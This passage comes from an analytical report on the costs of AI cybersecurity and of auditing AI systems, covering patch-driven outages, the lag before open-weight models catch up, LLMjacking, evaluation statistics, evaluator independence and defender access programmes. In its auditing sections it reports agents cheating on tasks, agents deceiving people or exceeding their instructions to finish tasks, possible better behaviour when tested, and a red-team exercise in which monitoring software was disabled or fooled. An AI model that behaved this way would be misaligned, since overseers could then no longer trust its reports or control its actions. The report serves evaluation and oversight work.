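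In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Stanciuc describes a report in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages were caused by rushed repairs to flaws AI models had found. The organisations wanted to fix the flaws before attackers with similar tools could use them. The report relied on three anonymous sources.

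The public evidence is weaker, but it points in the same direction for some of the outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Microsoft said that its outage was not caused by AI. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, which is compatible with several organisations separately making mistakes under the same pressure. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials warned that rushing to fix flaws can increase the risk of downtime.

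If hurried repairs did cause some of these outages, the defender's costs should include downtime, which can be far more expensive than the scan. A large bank can keep spare systems and staff to limit the damage. A small hospital or town council often has neither, so it may have good reasons to install repairs slowly.

### How long is the head start?

Defenders who can use the best closed models have about four to seven months before an open-weight model is equally good at security work. After that, attackers can run a model that good without a provider's permission. The estimates below are for two models from Z.ai.

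| Source | Open-weight model | Lag on security work |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar in security skills to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was less far behind in security than in general work. The six-to-seven-month estimate comes from Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI.

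The lag seems to have shortened. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and warned that its results for GLM-5.2 didn't show whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement seen in Mythos Preview. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at the kind of work that had set Mythos Preview apart. Anthropic sells a competing product, though CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for security work.

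Open-weight models that catch up with closed ones are usually cheaper too. AISI compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who waits for an open-weight model to catch up may therefore pay less than half of what early defenders paid, or even a fortieth.

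Defenders can use the cheaper models as well. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). A small team that could never have paid for Mythos Preview can now run similar scans, but so can attackers.

### Can poorly funded defenders use it?

A defender who can't afford a scan today can wait for the price to fall, but must leave enough of the head start to make repairs. The table shows the share of today's price a defender must be able to pay, depending on how long they can wait.

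| Time the defender can wait | If prices fall 5-fold a year | If prices fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 45% | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% | 53% |
| 1 month | 87% | 81% |

If defenders have a six-month head start and repairs take three months, they have to run the scan within the first three months. If prices fall at the faster rate, a defender would then need to be able to pay just over half of today's price. A defender who can afford only a tenth of today's price would have to wait almost 11 months, and by then attackers could have had an equally good open-weight model for nearly five months.

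So the head start mostly helps organisations that are only slightly short of money, or that someone else pays for. It also depends on approval, because Anthropic and Google let only approved defenders use some of their strongest models for security work. A volunteer with neither money nor approval gets a strong agent on the same day as the attackers, and has no repairs under way by then.

Many poorly funded organisations don't need to scan anything, because they write little or no software. A dentist's office benefits from Project Glasswing whenever it installs an update that resulted from the project, and it pays nothing for inference. It does need someone to install updates promptly.

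Defenders have less and less time to get repairs to users. Once a developer publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI measured what this costs using GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The model produced a working attack on each of six successive versions before the published repair had reached users, for about $1,000 per version. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now ships updates every week.

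The $1,000 leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including experiments and preliminary tests, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker who started from nothing might also have to spend far more than $1,000 on the first success, but could then repeat it cheaply. Spending about as much on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. An attacker can spend a large budget on a well-defended product and get nothing in return, which the simple model does not account for because it assumes one fixed chance of finding a flaw. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded against Chrome.

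Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship and then release them more quickly. Neither measure requires a more expensive agent, though faster releases leave less time for testing. Firefox has about 200 million users, so a faster release protects many people at a modest cost to one organisation.

### Attackers who don't pay

Attackers can avoid paying for inference by using someone else's account. Stealing access to AI models in this way is called "LLMjacking". *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which criminals reportedly used AI, includes cases from May 2024, October 2024 and February 2025. The security company Sysdig, which described the May 2024 case, estimated that this kind of theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

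In the simple model, $46,000 a day pays for 46 scans, which would find two or three flaws at no cost to the attacker. The victim who pays for the scans may be a potential defender. At that rate, a charity with $5,000 a month to spend on AI and no spending limit on its account could lose the whole amount in under three hours.

However, stolen access is less reliable than paid access. The owner or the provider may notice the spending and close the account, and the provider can still monitor what the attacker does and refuse dangerous requests. These risks make stolen accounts less suitable for long projects. Open-weight models cost money to run, but nobody can cut the attacker off, so they may become the better option for attackers as the models improve. Spending limits and alerts protect the account holder and cost very little to set up.

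Even attackers who pay may pay less than list price. Flat monthly plans have offered up to $8,000 of usage for $200, and providers can't easily tell at sign-up what a customer intends to do. Small defenders can get the same discount through these plans.

### Have attacks become more common?

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable change in the share of US adults affected by cyber incidents in the three months after Claude Fable 5 came out. It draws on surveys that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos conducted in June and September 2026.

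This is good evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on individuals, but it can't rule out a smaller increase. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, a rise to 12% in September would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. A rise in AI-assisted attacks would be even harder to detect if AI plays a part in few incidents. If AI was involved in one incident in 50 and the number of those incidents doubled, the total number of incidents would rise by only 2%.

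The polls also miss attacks on companies, governments and hospitals unless the people affected hear about them. Customers may learn of a stolen database months later, if at all. June is also an awkward starting point, because Mythos Preview had already existed for two months. GLM-5.3 had been out for only a few weeks by September, so the polls provide little evidence about what happens once attackers can run a strong open-weight model themselves.

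Reports of attacks involving AI have increased sharply. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself, compared with 13 the year before. But the list counts published reports, and journalists and security companies now have more reason to look for AI and write about it. About 70% of the listed cases came from one independent publisher.

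Security companies see a similar trend. The World Economic Forum's *AI speeds cybercrime by exposing flaws, and other cybersecurity news* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by hackers who used AI rose 89% in 2025. It also cites Verizon's finding that nearly a third of data breaches now begin with a software flaw, which has overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. Anthropic studied people who used AI for cyber operations and found that the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of its study year to 56% in the second.

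These figures are consistent with the polls. Criminals who used to work without AI may have started using it for much the same attacks, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. Repairs may also have stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Nobody has separated these effects, and the lack of a visible increase up to September doesn't show that defenders are spending enough.

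## Can outside auditors and safety researchers afford to work with frontier agents?

A well-funded evaluator can afford to test the strongest agents thoroughly, but most university groups and independent researchers probably can't. Finding a common fault takes a few dozen runs and costs hundreds of dollars, but showing that a dangerous behaviour is rare takes thousands of runs and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Some evidence is unavailable to outsiders whatever their budget, because only the companies that build the models have it.

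### How many runs does a reliable test need?

An agent that succeeds half the time may easily score 40% or 60% on a short test. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If the true success rate is *p* and the auditor makes *n* independent runs, then

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An agent's measured success rate falls within two standard errors of its true rate about 95% of the time. If the true rate is near 50%, a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 runs (0.25 / 0.05²). Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort costs an average of $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, so 100 runs at that price would cost $2,654. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 25 times as many runs (2,500) and cost $66,350.

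Comparing two agents takes more runs than measuring one, because both results vary by chance. If two agents truly differ by 5 points, an auditor needs about 800 runs of each for that difference to equal two standard errors. Those runs would cost around $42,500 if both agents cost as much as Fable. Giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results on each task can reduce the number of runs needed.

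Safety auditors often care about things an agent should almost never do, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If an agent does this in a share *q* of its runs, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a rate of one in a thousand, that chance drops to 5% after about 3,000 runs, so an auditor who sees 3,000 clean runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below *q*, an auditor needs about 3 / *q* clean runs.

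| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost with Claude Fable 5.2 | Cost with GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $7,962 | $282 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $79,620 | $2,820 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $796,200 | $28,200 |

One bad run makes the test more expensive, because the auditor then needs about 4,700 runs in total to show that bad runs happen less than once in a thousand. Those runs would cost $126,000 with Fable. An auditor who can afford only 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour. If customers ran the same agent a million times a day, that behaviour would occur about 1,000 times a day.

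Catching a badly behaved agent costs much less, because the auditor can stop at the first instance of misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in 4% of its runs, the auditor will need 25 runs on average to see it happen, which would cost about $660.

This reasoning holds only if the test runs resemble real use. An agent that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass all 3,000 runs, and paying for another 3,000 wouldn't show how it behaves outside tests.

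### What Gray Swan's cheating rates would cost to check

In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how many runs it would take to measure five of these rates with a standard error of one fifth of the rate. It uses the same cost of $26.54 per run for every model, so the total costs differ only because the cheating rates do.

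| Model | Cheating rate | Runs needed | Cost at $26.54 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 3,100 | $82,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 585 | $15,500 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 288 | $7,600 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 24 | $640 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15 | $400 |

Measuring the best-behaved model this precisely takes about 200 times as many runs as measuring the worst, so if developers make their agents safer, outside auditors will need larger budgets to confirm it. Ranking the models is easier, since about 300 runs each, or $7,900 per model, would be enough to tell Fable's 4.1% from Neon's 8.0%.

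The number of scenarios also matters. If Gray Swan ran each of its 25 scenarios equally often, Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could mean that it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others, or that it cheated occasionally in all of them. More runs of the same scenarios would show which is true, but they would reveal little about how Astra behaves in a new situation. Testing that requires new scenarios, and cheaper tokens do little to lower the cost of writing them.

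Auditors also need a way to detect cheating. The UK's AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes beyond the task's scope or breaks its rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that reads the model's full reasoning and actions. AISI adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it misses by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. If a monitor misses a quarter of the cheating, a measured rate of 0.8% means a true rate of about 1.1%.

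Reading the results of agent runs can cost more than producing them if no AI monitor screens them first. At 20 minutes per run, a person would need 1,000 hours to read 3,000 runs, which costs $120,000 at $120 an hour. Having Fable 5.2 read a 200,000-token record of each run would cost about $4,800 for input tokens, plus a little for its answers. A person would then have to read only the runs it flagged.

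### What evaluations have cost

Evaluations used to be cheap enough for a small academic group to run on several models. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is changing because newer models are larger and reason for longer. In their data, the average cost of running the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, but the cost for some models rose to thousands of dollars. They also cite a $5,000 test of how well GPT-4 used very long texts.

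Repeating a test to reduce the effect of chance multiplies its cost. Epoch AI runs many benchmarks 8 to 16 times per model, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If one run costs $2,000, 16 runs cost $32,000.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led project, is one of the largest academic efforts to test agents. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, at a cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At Fable 5.2's average cost on the Intelligence Index, the same number of runs would cost about $577,000, which shows how quickly a wide comparison becomes unaffordable. The project's actual cost today could differ, because the Index uses different and often longer tasks.

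Running the whole Intelligence Index on Fable 5.2 probably costs between $17,000 and $44,000 at list prices. Artificial Analysis reports that the run used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens. The lower figure assumes all the input was read from the cache, and the higher one assumes 90% was read from the cache and the rest was written to it at the five-minute rate.

| Evaluation | Cost |
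|---|---|
| Long-text test of GPT-4 | $5,000 |
| METR's speedrun test, for each model | Up to $10,000 |
| Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5.2 | $17,000 to $44,000 (estimate) |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models | About $40,000 |
| Epoch AI's attempts to attack Firefox | Over $100,000 |

Gundlach and colleagues argue that such costs have shifted testing from universities to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models. They value these firms' work but note that the firms share only part of their data. When they wrote, benchmark costs and past prices were often hidden or hard to obtain, so the researchers had to reconstruct old prices from saved copies of Artificial Analysis' website.

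Falling prices help auditors less than other users. A company can switch to a cheaper model with the same score, but an auditor studying the newest model has to test that model. Fable 5.2 costs about twice as much per index task as Fable 5.1, so an auditor with a fixed budget can afford about half as many runs, which makes the standard error about 40% larger.

Some nonprofits can afford to test frontier agents. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Making 3,000 runs with one model from each of four companies would cost about $318,000 at Fable's rate, less than half a percent of that sum. For a group with $100,000 a year, testing a single model this way would use about four fifths of its budget.

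### How a small budget makes a model look weaker

An auditor who stops an agent too early will underestimate what it can do with a larger budget. Suppose an agent can finish 40% of a set of tasks for under $5 each and another 25% for between $5 and $50, and can't finish the rest. An auditor who stops every run at $5 would report a 40% success rate, while a customer who allows $50 would get 65%. Both AISI and Lyptus Research saw results on security tasks improve a good deal when they raised the token budget.

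Making too few attempts can have the same effect. If an agent has a 3% chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, an auditor who makes ten attempts will see no success 74% of the time, while an attacker who makes 100 will get in at least once 95% of the time. At Fable's average cost per attempt, the auditor spends $265 and the attacker $2,654. The attacker also learns at once which attempt worked, without having to check the results.

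Auditors can reduce this problem by giving a small share of the tasks a much larger budget. For example, 100 runs capped at $5 and 20 runs capped at $50 would cost at most $1,500. If the success rate is still rising at the higher cap, the auditor can publish the result as a lower bound and state the budget. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish costs and token use much more widely, since a score alone doesn't show whether a model is more efficient or used more computing.

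A tight schedule can also limit a test. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before Anthropic released it. Completing 3,000 runs of 44 minutes each in that time would require at least ten agents running in parallel around the clock and a rate limit high enough to support them.

METR itself tested Mythos 5.1 on only a few tasks, including a research assignment and a cheaper version of its speedrun test. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If each benchmark cost $2,000, repeating them all would cost $424,000. Using the company's results saves time and money, but the auditor then has to trust how the company set up the tests, including their budgets.

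### Who pays for the tests?

An evaluator that takes money from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR avoids payment from AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But AI companies do give it what METR calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

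METR could probably pay for many of those tokens itself, at least for models that anyone can buy. A smaller group may not be able to. If a group with an annual budget of $100,000 gets free tokens worth $80,000 from a company, losing them could end the group's work on that company's models. A company that supplies the tokens may also be able to see which tests a group is running.

Anthropic pays one of its other evaluators directly. In September 2026, it said it would fund a team from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The Accenture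 contract seems hard to reconcile with the condition on financial dependence, although Accenture is very large and the contract may be a small part of its income.

Control over the published text can matter as much as payment. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this at the top of its summary, which helps readers judge the result but doesn't show them what changed.

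SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it lacks independence, staff and authority. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw from this work if it followed the rules for financial auditors. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

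The point about authority is the strongest of these. METR disclosed the social ties itself, and it has published conclusions that differ from Anthropic's. More donations could pay for more staff and a separate office but wouldn't give METR the right to enter a company that no longer wanted it there.

### Research budgets inside and outside the companies

Researchers at leading AI companies can run far more agents than most researchers elsewhere. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. As a rough guide to the cost of heavy use, the top 1% of American businesses in Ramp's data spend $10,200 per employee each month. A university lab with five researchers would need $612,000 a year to match that.

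The companies also pay less for the same work. If serving a model costs a quarter of its list price, as SemiAnalysis estimates, a company could make 3,000 runs for about $20,000 instead of $79,620. The saving is smaller when chips are scarce.

An agent that works around the clock can cost more than a person. Fable 5.2 at max effort costs $26.54 for 44 minutes, or about $36 an hour, $6,100 a week or $316,000 a year. Work with slow tools would cost somewhat less per hour. A person who works 2,000 hours a year at $120 an hour costs $240,000, and a doctoral student costs much less. The agent may get more done, but a lab can't easily move money from a student's salary to tokens halfway through a grant.

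Anthropic has already used agents as safety researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

A university lab could easily download small open models for a similar experiment, but the agents would be harder to pay for. Running ten copies of Fable 5.2 nonstop for a week at max effort would cost about $61,000, not including the cost of training the small models. This isn't an estimate of what Anthropic spent, because its experiment came before Fable 5.2. A lab could spend much less by using lower effort or a cheaper agent, since the agents only have to be good enough to design and run the experiments.

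Flat monthly plans make small studies much more affordable. In October, a $200 Claude plan covered roughly 190 average index tasks a month with Fable 5.1. A student could do 100 runs in one month on that plan instead of paying about $1,300 by the token. But 3,000 runs would take 16 months, and Fable 5.1 would be very old by then.

People without large token budgets can still contribute a lot. Stewart reports that frontier models can't yet automate AI research, based on Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark. A researcher with a good idea and a few well-chosen experiments may therefore still learn more than a company team that runs thousands of poorly chosen ones.

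### Which questions need a frontier agent?

Researchers can study many AI safety questions without the strongest agents. They need those agents mainly when the answer has to be about a specific one, rather than about how models work in general.

| Question | Suitable model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new training method reduce sycophancy? | Small open model | Researchers have to retrain the model many times |
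| Which parts of a model produce a false answer? | Small open model | Researchers need the model's parameters |
| What mistakes do agents make over dozens of steps? | Large open-weight model | Small models often can't complete enough steps |
| How often does the newest agent cheat? | The newest agent | Another model may cheat more or less often |
| How much could the newest agent help an attacker? | The newest agent, with approval | Safeguards on the public version can hide the answer |

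For the first two questions, small open models have an advantage besides their low cost, because outsiders can't freely retrain closed models or examine their inner workings at any price. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone with access to a frontier model has to repeat the experiment.

Large open-weight models offer a compromise. Amazon's Ergo cost $1.41 per task on its software tests, so 3,000 similar runs would cost about $4,200. But Ergo failed most of Amazon's very long tasks. An agent that gets stuck early may never reach the point where it might hide a mistake, so a clean record could reflect a lack of ability instead of good behaviour.

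Frontier agents matter most to researchers studying what the strongest systems do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. To judge whether agents would attempt harmful actions, METR relied on real incidents, agents' cheating in its tests and information about how the companies trained their models. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. To finish hard tasks, or appear to finish them, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

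### What money doesn't buy

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 used very little inference. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours, or $132,000 of labour at $120 an hour. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The assessment was valuable mainly because METR could see information that Anthropic doesn't publish.

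METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It also studied internal records on computing, staffing and AI use, along with benchmark results for released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain even with that access. Bot Mutiny reports that benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

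METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though it called that figure very uncertain. An outsider who tested every public model thousands of times could measure how quickly scores were rising, but not how much of the speed-up came from AI, new staff or more computing. METR was confident that training compute didn't cause the speed-up, because it hadn't grown faster.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

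Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a precise account of how a leading company trains better models could help its rivals catch up. But secrecy would also protect the company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

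Anthropic limited what METR could examine as well as what it could publish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

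Even with this restricted access, METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic's public documents alone might not have supported. METR read a private version of the risk report Anthropic had published in August, along with other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

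Inside access also lets evaluators test a company's safeguards. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent to test whether the company's monitoring software would catch it. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to the *Progress Report*. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR judged that this would be very hard for models at the time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research later found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified that.

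In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This access could let METR answer some of the questions that the autumn assessment left open, but it makes METR's work depend even more on Anthropic's cooperation. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the assessment team had also received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

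## Which programmes and rules widen access, and what are the risks?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged more than $1.1 billion in free or subsidised AI, training and support for people who defend software. They have announced much less for auditors and safety researchers, and they decide for themselves who may use their strongest security models.

Credits, vouchers or free public computing help people who can't afford an agent, but cost isn't the only barrier. People who can pay but keep hitting a rate limit need reserved capacity, and those the provider won't approve need clear criteria and a way to appeal.

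A volunteer can face approval requirements, usage limits and extra charges all at once. Under the October rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an open-source maintainer approved to use Claude Mythos 5.1 on a Pro plan still had to pay for it based on usage. On a Max plan, the maintainer could use up to half of the weekly limit on Mythos and Fable combined before paying extra.

### Who gets approved?

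Anthropic's first defender programme, Project Glasswing, mostly admitted large organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

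Choosing members this way makes sense when places are scarce, because one fix to widely used software protects many people. But a town's water company would rarely qualify. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had admitted.

In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to individuals and smaller organisations through three tiers and moved Glasswing's members to the highest one. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood after Mythos 5.2 came out in November.

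| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

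An individual needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of their security work. Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. A firm may have to spend a lot on certificates and equipment before it can apply.

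OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for common defensive work and a Red tier for more sensitive work, such as writing attack code. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. An approved volunteer therefore gets less security help from OpenAI's best general model than an approved company does. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first offered the model to a small number of customers.

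Google also gave Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected defenders, through a programme called Fairwind, Franzen reports. For biology, Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the programme's members only as vetted organisations, and they pay the standard token prices.

A provider can also share a model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. Since August, companies on Claude's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't instruct the model to do anything else, such as write an attack. This lets Anthropic serve many more defenders without vetting each one as thoroughly, though small projects rarely have an Enterprise plan.

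### Who gets free usage?

The table compares the main funds for defenders. The figures for Anthropic's newer fund come from the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and from an OpenAI web page about its open-source work. Some of OpenAI's sums may overlap.

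| Fund | Value | Intended recipients | Who has received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April) | Up to $100 million in credits | Organisations with critical software | About 200 members by June, though not all necessarily used credits |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September) | $1 billion in access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers | No count at launch |
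| Cybersecurity Grant Program (February) | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws | Four companies named in April |
| Defender Advantage Fund (August) | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software | A few large pilot grants planned |
| OpenAI's open-source support | $17 million in credits and direct support | Maintainers | 41 projects under review |

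A week before OpenAI pledged its billion-dollar fund, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter asking AI developers to give defenders access to models and help using them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. The fund isn't cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. If OpenAI spent all of it on credits and serving them cost a quarter of list price, as SemiAnalysis estimates for AI models, the fund would cost the company about $250 million.

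It is unclear how much of this money will reach organisations that couldn't have paid on their own. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, but these included security companies and defence organisations, and OpenAI didn't say how many received a subsidy. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that the form doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding or a date.

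The first four recipients of the $10 million programme were the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Choosing teams with a track record probably wastes less of the money, and their work can protect projects that never apply, but this approach doesn't help capable newcomers get started.

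Credits also can't pay the people who check reports and approve repairs. Alongside the $100 million in Glasswing credits, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. At $120 an hour, the cash would pay for about 33,000 hours of work, or about 17 people for a year. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which it runs with Trail of Bits, helps maintainers more directly by having experts check findings and test repairs before the maintainers decide what to accept.

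Smaller projects and utilities may get more from ready-made services or training than from credits. OpenAI says Codex for Open Source, which offers free security scans, has reached more than 1,000 projects, according to SecurityBrief US. OpenAI is also working with an organisation that shares security information among US states and local governments. In a pilot, they will train public-sector and water-system defenders and give them access to Daybreak.

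Researchers outside security have fewer and smaller options. Anthropic (2026) gives scientists access to its models through AI for Science, which invited proposals on rare diseases in July. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in credits in 2025. The credits can't be spent on Claude Fable 5.2, but $1,000 would pay for 37 average tasks with that model. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the £15 million Alignment Project in 2025 to support safety research, with grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon.

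### What a $10,000 grant buys

OpenAI says its original cybersecurity grants came in increments of $10,000 from a $1 million fund. An average Intelligence Index task costs $26.54 with Fable 5.2 at max effort, so $10,000 pays for 376 tasks. The table shows what the same sum would buy in a year.

| Agent | Price per task | Tasks for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 today | $26.54 | 376 |
| An equally good agent in a year, if prices fall 5-fold | $5.31 | 1,883 |
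| An equally good agent in a year, if prices fall 13-fold | $2.04 | 4,898 |
| The best agent in a year, if the frontier cost rises 3-fold | $79.62 | 125 |

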